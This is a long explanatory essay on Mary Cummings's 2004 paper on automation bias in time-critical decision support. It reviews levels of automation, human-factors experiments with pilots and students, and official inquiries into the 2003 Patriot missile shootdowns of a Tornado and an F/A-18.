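# Cummings's 2004 Paper on Automation Bias in Time-Critical Decision Support

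## The 2004 paper and the ideas it built on

*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* is a six-page 2004 conference paper by Mary L. (Missy) Cummings, an American engineer who studies how people work with automated systems. It concerns decision support systems, which filter information, offer options or recommend an action to a person who then decides. Cummings argues that people who are short of time tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. She concludes that designers should limit how much of a decision they give to the computer in fast-changing work such as air traffic control and military command. She mostly reviews accidents and other researchers' experiments, and adds one experiment of her own on retargeting missiles.

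*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft book chapter by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, places the paper at the Intelligent Systems conference held in Chicago by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the professional society of US aerospace engineers. The events calendar in the summer 2004 issue of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) magazine dates the conference to 20–22 September. Cummings was then an assistant professor in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

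Cummings was a US Navy pilot from 1988 to 1999, and in 2003 she finished a doctorate at the University of Virginia on controlling missiles in flight. She studied the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile then in design that operators would be able to redirect after launch. Cummings and Guerlain write in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the Navy foresaw as many as 128 missiles in a single strike, and wanted some of them to circle until a target appeared. Nobody yet had the job of redirecting them, so the engineers had no existing practice to copy and had to work out how much of the decision the computer should make. In the 2004 paper, Cummings takes up the same design problem for decision aids in general.

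### Supervising a computer

In human supervisory control, a person intermittently directs and monitors a process that a computer runs. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, did much to develop the idea, and MIT's repository lists a 2004 report on supervisory control in networked warfare by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan. In Sheridan's diagram, the person gives commands through controls, the computer passes them to the machinery, sensors measure the result, and the computer presents it on a display. The person has no direct contact with the process, so they can find out that the display is wrong only by checking it against something else.

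According to Cummings and colleagues, the arrangement also means that military operators of systems such as the Tomahawk and the Patriot air-defence missile do less manual control and more planning and decision-making. The designer must therefore decide which tasks to give the person and which to give the computer.

The oldest well-known guide to dividing work between people and machines is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, routine repetition, calculation and other deductive reasoning, short-term storage of information, and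 doing many things at once.

The list is useful for tasks that clearly suit either a person or a computer, but missile retargeting includes work suited to each. Finding which missiles have enough fuel to reach a new target and the right warhead for it is a search by fixed rules, which a person would do very badly with 128 missiles in the air. Choosing the best of those candidates calls for human judgment because, as Cummings and Guerlain point out, it is ambiguous what "optimal" means in that setting. The designer therefore needs some way of describing how person and computer share the decision.

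### Ten levels of automation

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank presented a scale that runs from no computer help to a computer that acts alone. The table paraphrases the version that Cummings and Guerlain use, which includes changes that Christopher Wickens and colleagues made in 1998.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
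| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
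| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Cummings's argument depends on levels 3 to 6. In an invented example, a dispatcher with twelve ambulances receives an emergency call. At level 3, the software shows her three suitable ambulances and she picks one. At level 4, it shows her only ambulance 7; she can still send another, but she has to find it herself. At level 5, ambulance 7 leaves as soon as she clicks "approve". At level 6, it leaves in fifteen seconds unless she stops it.

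She has the final say in all four arrangements, but they differ greatly in how much she must do to send an ambulance. With three candidates, she has to compare them, however quickly. With one recommendation, she only has to agree, and at level 6 the ambulance goes without her doing anything. Military writers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception", and the Patriot has a mode for each.

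The level numbers are less exact than they look. In the 2004 paper, Cummings describes her experiment as a comparison of levels 3 and 4, while Cummings and Guerlain call the same two conditions levels 1 and 2. Levels 3 and 4 fit the printed scale better, because even the simpler version of the aid marked which missiles could reach the target. A single system can also have different levels for different tasks. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. "High automation" in the 2004 paper is best read as describing the level of automation in choosing an action.

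### Automation bias and its neighbours

The paper's psychology comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots and students working with automated aids during the 1990s. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka frames the underlying question as whether people are less vigilant in automated settings than in others. Mosier and Skitka proposed that people use the computer's output as a shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves.

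Cummings takes her definition of automation bias from this work. She defines it as disregarding, or not looking for, contradictory information because one has accepted a computer's answer as correct. Cummings and Guerlain word it slightly differently, as a belief that the computer's solutions are always correct. The 2004 wording is more useful because it is much easier for an experimenter to observe whether someone checked than to establish what they believed about computers in general.

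Mosier and Skitka divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. A commission error is following an automated instruction or recommendation that is wrong. For example, the dispatcher's software might be designed to flash when a caller has waited too long. If it fails to flash and she therefore overlooks a call visible in her queue, she makes an omission error. If the software recommends ambulance 7, whose route crosses a bridge that the incident log lists as closed, and she sends it without opening the log, she makes a commission error.

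These are cases of bias because contrary evidence was available. If the log had contained nothing about the bridge, the dispatcher would have had the bad luck to follow a normally good aid on the one night it was wrong, which may have been perfectly reasonable. Counting how often people follow wrong advice therefore measures automation bias only if they could have known better.

Three other terms lie close by, and the same dispatcher can illustrate them:

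- **Complacency** is a slackening of attention to a system that seems to be working. After months without a fault she stops glancing at the queue. No particular recommendation need be involved, although an omission error may well be the result, and the line between the two is thin.
- **Confirmation bias** is seeking out support for a belief one already holds and discounting what counts against it. Before the software has offered anything, she has a hunch that ambulance 7 is closest, and she looks only at the reports that agree. A person can do this with no computer in the room.
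- **Assimilation bias** is bending new information to fit the picture one already has. She does read that the bridge is closed, and takes it to mean the footbridge.

The last two can feed automation bias once the computer's answer has become the belief she is protecting. Writers on automation do not always keep the terms separate, and they classify complacency in different ways. Cummings and Guerlain list it among the drawbacks of using automation, whereas Cummings and colleagues list it, along with boredom, among the problems of automating too little.

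### The argument and its support

Cummings does not set her case out formally, but it comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decision aids are brittle, meaning that they fail in conditions their designers did not provide for.
2. People cannot easily check the output of a complex algorithm.
3. People save mental effort where they can, and deferring to the computer saves it.
4. Time pressure makes them defer more.
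5. High levels of automation are therefore unwise where conditions change and time is short.

Good evidence supports the claim that decision aids are brittle. Cummings (2006) restates the point in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* and cites studies of two real kinds of decision aid, one for blood-bank laboratories and one for flight planning. The missile work provides an example. If an intelligence agency warns that a second target will probably appear soon, the commander may want to hold back the missile that best suits the first. Cummings and Guerlain observe that designers cannot in general program such a warning into the algorithm, so it will still recommend that missile. Cummings also claims more broadly that no algorithm can always be right, because the world is too unpredictable. This is surely true, but it doesn't establish how often a given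 aid will be wrong. That rate matters because an aid that fails once in ten thousand cases needs a different design from one that fails once in ten.

The claim that operators have difficulty checking the computer's recommendations rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The clearest version of the argument uses the decision ladder, a chart that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised in 1976 to map the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. For a missile, the steps include observing how missiles and targets are paired, identifying candidates, predicting the consequences of each choice, and comparing them. The operator learns something new at each step. Cummings and Guerlain treat automation as a shortcut across the ladder. The computer still goes through the steps, but the operator no longer learns from them. At level 5 or 6, the operator therefore has little to test the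 answer against at the final confirmation. This persuasively explains why approving a recommendation differs from making a decision, though a diagram cannot show how well people actually check. Some later evidence supports the explanation. In preliminary results reported by Cummings and colleagues, military users found that a more automated graphical display gave too little detail for them to understand the problem completely.

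In the paper, Cummings uses "transparent" for automation whose workings the user does not see, as one looks through a window without noticing the glass. In writing on AI today, the word usually has the opposite meaning, a system whose workings people can inspect. Her usage varies. Her chapter with Mitchell and Sheridan describes a "lack of automation transparency" as one cause of operators losing track of a situation.

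Cummings and colleagues base their claim about mental effort on the work of Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor, social psychologists who held that people generally think no harder than they need to. The experiments on automation show that people accept bad recommendations, but they are weaker evidence about why. A person may defer out of laziness, because the aid has been right every time so far, or because an instructor told them to trust it, and each cause would need a different remedy.

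The paper's title reflects its premise that time pressure makes automation bias worse, but the support for this premise is weaker than one would expect. Cummings and colleagues remark that time pressure was a component of all the laboratory studies they cite for automation bias, and they treat this as a link to real accidents. However, a study in which everyone is under time pressure cannot show that the pressure made the bias worse. Showing that requires comparing the same task with more time and with less. Cummings's laboratory at MIT later ran an experiment of this kind. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with the help of a planning aid, and changed the time requirements towards the end of the mission. Their main hypothesis was that people under time pressure rely more on automation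 to cope with the added workload. This is close to Cummings's premise but not identical, since someone can use an aid more without checking it less.

Cummings objects to high levels of automation where conditions keep changing, but she accepts that they are often best for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail. The four premises give a reason for worry in changing conditions, but they do not settle the matter, because too little automation also does harm. Among the harms, Cummings and colleagues list overloaded memory in routine tasks under time pressure, people's own biases and rules of thumb, and decisions that vary from one occasion to the next. A dispatcher with ten seconds to decide is, if Cummings is right, more likely to accept a bad recommendation, but she is also more likely to choose badly from a list of twelve options. Which mistake is more common, and which does more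 harm, has to be measured for each task.

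## The experiments behind the paper and its advice to designers

Cummings's example of an omission error is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in December 1972. The crew were circling near Miami, relying on the autopilot to hold their altitude while they checked whether a landing-gear light had failed. One of them disconnected the altitude hold without noticing, probably by nudging the control column, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades, killing 101 people. The altimeters had shown the descent throughout. The case fits the definition imperfectly, because a chime sounded when the aircraft left its altitude and nobody reacted. It is also unclear whether relying on the autopilot caused the crash, since a distracted crew flying by hand might have lost height too.

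### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the missing comparison in an experiment published in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. Eighty students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned those students that the computer could fail, whereas the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

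When the computer gave no alert, students using it missed 41% of the events, while students without it missed 3%. Both groups faced the same events on the same gauges, so this is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, but there is no comparable figure for the other group because they received no instructions from it.

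In her 2006 article, Cummings cites a more striking number from the same experiment, that 39 of 40 subjects made commission errors. She takes this to mean that they "almost always" followed wrong instructions, which is incorrect, though the count is about right. The percentages in Skitka's report fit 39 students, each with six chances to make a commission error: one made none, two made one, seven made two, six made three, five made four, nine made five and nine made all six. Nearly everyone therefore went wrong at least once, but the average student did so on 3.92 of the six occasions, or 65%, and about a quarter followed the computer's wrong instructions at most twice.

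The students with the computer still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They also underestimated the computer, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can defer to a computer without believing that it is always right.

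Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

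### Planning a route

Following instructions about gauges is much simpler than the decisions that most concern Cummings. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a task closer to those decisions in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They gave 30 airline pilots four flights to reroute around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits that they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and received a suggested route automatically.

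The 2004 paper reports that 40% of the pilots reasoned less or not at all. The original results are harder to summarise. For cases 1 and 3, the table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, who chose the computer's route. For cases 2 and 4, it gives the number who passed the storm on the same side as that route.

| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Drew their own | Could ask the computer | Received a suggestion |
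|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Best on time and fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly quicker, but in the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the third case, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms that might have merged. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose that route, compared with one of the ten who drew their own. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3). The pilots were much less willing to follow the computer here than in the first two cases.

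Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own routes. Several examined a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and then fell back on the computer's eastern route without asking how far they could trust the forecast for it. Layton and colleagues explicitly reject blind acceptance as the explanation. The pilots seem to have treated the computer's plan as the default and kept it once they found a fault in the alternative.

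The first case fits the 40% description better. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes tried going both north and south of the storm, and none of the other twenty did. Drawing a route one leg at a time also made pilots zoom in on the turn, where they could see how close the storm would be. Most of the others judged a finished route on a map of the whole country. This did no harm because all the northern routes were reasonable, but the case shows how a recommendation can remove a step at which people would have noticed a problem.

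In the second case, the pilots with the least help did worst. Four of them flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

Cummings also draws on two experiments in which people had 20 to 125 seconds to replan a route on a screen after the hazards changed. As she would predict, participants were reluctant to depart from highly automated suggestions even when they could have improved them considerably. However, automation helped most when time was shortest, and people made more routing errors with a middle level of automation than with full automation or none. These last two results count against trying to make urgent decisions safer by slightly reducing the automation.

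### Redirecting missiles

In her own experiment, Cummings tested whether a ranked recommendation would help someone choose which Tomahawk to redirect. The 2004 paper describes the task as redirecting one of 8 to 16 missiles in flight. Cummings and Guerlain give a fuller account of the method. The participants were 64 University of Virginia undergraduates who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed.

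Each student had a printed grid of missiles and targets, which showed how much time remained to redirect each missile that could reach the new target. They circled their choice while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. Every student did this once with the plain grid and once with a grid that also ranked three candidates, using circles that ran from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The 2004 paper calls these two versions levels 3 and 4, and Cummings and Guerlain call them levels 1 and 2. Half the students were also given intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

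Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < .001). The ranking made no significant difference to how often they were right (p = .222), even though its recommendation was wrong for half of them, a failure rate too high for naval use. With the ranking, students were right significantly less often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was correct (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain conclude that the aid appears to induce a bias, but concede that their test does not establish cause and effect.

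The last comparison is weak evidence, because students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so they faced a harder question as well as worse advice. Some of them might have overlooked its significance even without a ranking on the page. Comparing students who had the same intelligence with and without the ranking would separate the two explanations, but Cummings and Guerlain do not report that comparison. Their use of McNemar's test is also odd, because the test is for pairs of answers from the same people, and by their description each student saw either a correct recommendation or a wrong one. However, students took no longer when the intelligence contradicted the ranking, which supports Cummings and Guerlain's interpretation because people normally slow down on a harder problem.

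Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype. The computer would find the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. They describe this as a conservative choice for a weapon that had no experienced operators yet, and they planned to reconsider it after watching people use the prototype. The experiment justifies this caution, but it is weak evidence for a general rule against ranking.

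### The advice to designers

Cummings advises designers to match the level of automation to the task, and the route-planning results suggest doing this separately for each part of a task. The computer was good at finding where a detour would save the most fuel, while the pilots were better at doubting a forecast. She prefers filtering options to ranking them for the same reason, and the Tomahawk experiment directly supports this preference.

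She also recommends status displays, which show the current situation, over command displays, which give instructions, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This rule comes from Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment with pilots whose aircraft iced up in flight. As Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe the design in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), one display showed pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also showed them how to respond. Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was correct. They did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. Their performance suffered more when the wrong information came with a command.

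Sarter and Schroeder compared wrong advice with no advice, so their result is much better evidence than the Tomahawk experiment that a recommendation can itself mislead. But their status display also misled pilots, because it gave a diagnosis, which can be wrong. A filtered list has the same weakness. If the software wrongly leaves out the best missile, the operator has no recommendation to question and little reason to look for what is missing.

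Following McGuirl and Sarter (2003), Cummings also suggests that displays show how an aid's reliability changes over time. This is sensible given Skitka's experiment, in which students knew that the computer could fail but still did not catch the failures. People who have only a general warning have no reason to check one alert rather than another, but if they could see reliability drop, they would know when checking is most worthwhile.

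Manzey and colleagues tested whether a lower level of automation protects people from wrong advice. They had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a spacecraft. Fourteen diagnosed faults without an aid, and the rest each had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also recommended a response, and the third also carried out the response once the student approved. After a long run of correct diagnoses, all three aids gave a wrong one.

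The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students with the first aid, 50% with the second and 36% with the third, and the differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Giving the computer less to do after the diagnosis therefore did not visibly protect students, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment did not test a computer that offered no diagnosis and only showed the readings. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment on military command decisions, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which favours Cummings's position because wrong advice did most harm when the aid recommended one specific option.

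Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Operators may therefore fail to take in the evidence even if a designer makes them open it before they approve a recommendation.

### How reliable an aid must be

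Few real aids are perfectly reliable, so the rule on status displays would exclude nearly every command display. Numbers from Skitka's experiment can illustrate whether the rule is too strict. Suppose that people miss 3% of events when they work alone, miss 41% of the events on which an aid fails, and miss nothing when it works. If the aid fails on a share *f* of events, people who use it miss 0.41 × *f* of all events, which is less than 3% as long as *f* is below 0.03/0.41, or about 7%. An aid that failed once in twenty events would still prevent more misses than it caused.

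The simple version leaves out the mistakes people make even when an aid is working, but the overall scores in Skitka's report permit a fuller estimate. On the 88 events where the computer was right, students who had it responded correctly about 94% of the time and those without it about 82%, a gain of nearly 13 percentage points. On the 12 events where it failed, subtraction gives about 47% with the computer and 99% without it, a loss of roughly 52 points. Gains and losses balance when the aid fails on about 20% of events. This estimate is rough, because correct responses and misses are different measures, but it is almost three times the first one.

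Both calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the aid fails only in emergencies, where a miss does ten times the usual harm. In the simple version, the harm without the aid is then 0.03 × (1 − *f*) + 0.3 × *f*, the harm with it is 4.1 × *f*, and the break-even rate falls from 7% to under 1%. This is a realistic worry because decision aids can be brittle. For a missile or an aircraft, an average error rate is therefore a poor guide unless the designer also knows in which situations the errors occur.

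### Time pressure, training and experience

Later experiments support the claim that people rely on automation more when they are short of time. In a missile-planning experiment, Boussemart and colleagues gave 16 people five minutes per scenario, and in one of the two scenarios they reversed the priorities with ninety seconds left. The odds that a participant would call on the computer's plan doubled. Neither performance nor the sequence of steps people used changed significantly. The computer always produced a workable plan, though seldom the best one, so the experiment could not show whether people under pressure are worse at catching serious errors. The participant with the highest score under pressure trusted the computer's plan and then reassigned two missiles by hand.

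Deferring more to an aid can improve performance when the aid is good. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. The later study found this benefit only when the target was difficult to find. Cummings is probably right that time pressure makes people defer, but whether this harms their performance depends on how the aid's accuracy compares with their own.

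Training has had mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that those who had learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those who had ordinary training. Learning about the errors did not reduce the number of events students missed when the computer gave no alert. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce either error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the instructions or giving students a co-pilot. But in a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes in her 2006 article, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these findings if "prevent"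 means "eliminate".

Experience offers only partial protection. The pilots in the route-planning study averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between their experience and their performance. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were more likely to follow the computer.

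## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: the paper's account and the official inquiries

One of Cummings's military examples is the Patriot, the US Army air-defence system whose missiles shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The 2004 paper covers the shootdowns in a few sentences and misdates the war to 2004. Cummings describes the Patriot as a level 6 system and writes that its operators had ten seconds to veto a launch. She adds that the displays were confusing and that the operators had too little training and failed to veto the computer's mistakes. If she is right, the shootdowns are in one respect better evidence than experiments with students, because soldiers were making decisions with lives at stake. The official inquiries support only part of her account.

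### Two modes and ten seconds

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery's computer tracks and classifies objects but launches nothing until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where objects are far easier to misidentify, and early studies he took part in suggested that its algorithms were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft.

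The Army fielded the Patriot in 1984 with instructions not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war with unwarranted trust in automatic mode, and his warnings in 1992 had no effect.

Cummings cites a 2003 briefing by the US 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command for the ten-second figure. She repeats the figure in her 2006 article and cites the command again. The figure may come from a timeline that also appears in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli 2004), a set of slides by an MIT student who credits the same command. In this timeline, radar and other sensors take about 20 seconds to detect a launch, the crew take 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and preparing the missile takes another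 20 seconds. If Cummings relied on this timeline, ten seconds was the shortest time a crew might need to identify a target, not a fixed period for a veto.

British investigators found that the crew in the first shootdown had about a minute to decide. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a later policy article, still uses the shorter figure, giving the operator less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

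### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) draws on the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

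The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and its failure to answer IFF. The rule covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and it was so broad that an aircraft starting its descent could fit it. The RAF board of inquiry thought the rule should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted IFF challenges, but it lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly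 with a fuller picture of the airspace.

Automation bias would require the crew to have disregarded contradictory information, but they had little to disregard. They made a check that seemed to confirm what the computer showed. The check was not independent, because the computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Bertuccelli notes that Patriot crews could also call up a track's flight history or ask other sources, such as radar aircraft. The Ministry of Defence does not report whether this crew tried either. The symbol on their screen was a diagnosis rather than an instruction to fire, but it still misled them, much as the status display misled pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment.

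The best evidence for automation bias is how quickly the crew fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. This crew were following doctrine rather than taking Mosier and Skitka's mental shortcut. To be more sceptical, they would have had to depart from their training.

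Cummings's account of a failed veto is also doubtful in this case. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which sounds more like approving a launch than failing to stop one. However, Hawley links both shootdowns to automatic mode, and Bertuccelli says they are "believed" to have happened in that mode. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF. It found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

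### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down one of two US Navy F/A-18s returning from central Iraq to their aircraft carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident in the other reports. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

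Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area.

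The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command describes a deliberate order based on a mistaken identification, while Hawley describes an officer who forgot, or did not know, what his order would do. Central Command also treats the track as the misidentified aircraft, whereas Hawley attributes it to radar interference. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true, since a commander can reject a board's recommendation.

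Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how interference could produce a false missile. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who studies missile defence, starts from the way a radar measures distance, by timing how long a pulse takes to reach an object and return. If a similar radar nearby is tracking the same aircraft, its pulses also bounce off the aircraft and can arrive slightly later. The radar may treat that delay as extra distance. For a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and ignoring the small difference between the two paths, the error is:

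(300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s) ÷ 2 = 15 km

The radar therefore shows a "ghost" about 15 km beyond the aircraft. The ghost appears higher than the aircraft because it lies along the same upward line of sight. At certain altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

If this happened on 2 April, agreement between batteries was much weaker evidence than the operators thought, because the same interference can create ghosts on more than one screen. The corroboration that Central Command described may therefore not have been independent. The case resembles automation bias in that the operators trusted what their machines showed, although they relied on several reports rather than a single recommendation.

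Hawley's account points to a different error, which human-factors researchers call mode confusion, in which a person loses track of what the machine will do in its current setting. The tactical director had not yet accepted any recommendation to fire. The Army board's criticism comes closest to the failed veto in the 2004 paper, because the board held that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this criticism an obvious case of hindsight bias.

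The standby arrangement is also a warning for designers who follow Cummings's advice to keep people involved. Commanders had added a human step to an automatic process to delay launches, without changing the mode, and that step caused a launch.

### Rival explanations

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists poor identification as the first problem. The military's encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The second problem was isolation. The links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships were too weak for them to share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Both problems clearly apply to the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board concluded that a working IFF reply would have prevented it, and that a more patient crew probably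 would have too. Isolation explains less about the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several units were in contact and reinforced each other's mistake.

The Defense Science Board's third finding, on how the Patriot operated, gives Cummings more support. The system's protocol was "largely automatic," and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but suited Iraq poorly. The board also said the displays needed changing and recommended giving operators more control.

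Hawley puts more weight on training and on what commanders expected of their crews. After 1991 the Army shortened Patriot training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Instructors relied on rote drills, and the prevailing view was that crews should trust the system without question. Major Douglas's Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) supports him on training. It describes soldiers' general knowledge of the Patriot's start-up settings, and of how those settings affect the air battle, as "minimal", and concludes that training problems may have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents.

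Despite this emphasis, Hawley partly agrees with Cummings, reporting that investigators identified Patriot crews' unwarranted reliance on automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns. But he attributes much of the cause to the Army, which taught crews to trust the system and gave them too little experience to judge when it was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, supports this view. It compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that doctrine and training can build automation bias into an organisation.

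In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought the Patriot's software. He argues that the contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first and soldiers try the product only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. His strongest evidence is that operational testing had already revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because they would still have had very little time and information to justify overruling the computer.

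He also considers the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack will inevitably fail through unexpected interactions. Hawley applies it to both shootdowns, but Ding thinks it best fits the F/A-18 shootdown, where nearby radars interfered with each other, because ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado's loss and most of the IFF problems were well known.

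Ding's argument explains the broad classification rule better than automation bias does, but it doesn't show how much a different way of buying software would have helped. He examines three accidents and one success (the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 Kabul evacuation). Four cases cannot show how often waterfall projects turn out safe. His doubt about experienced crews is hard to reconcile with the RAF board's finding that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

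### How often a warning would be wrong

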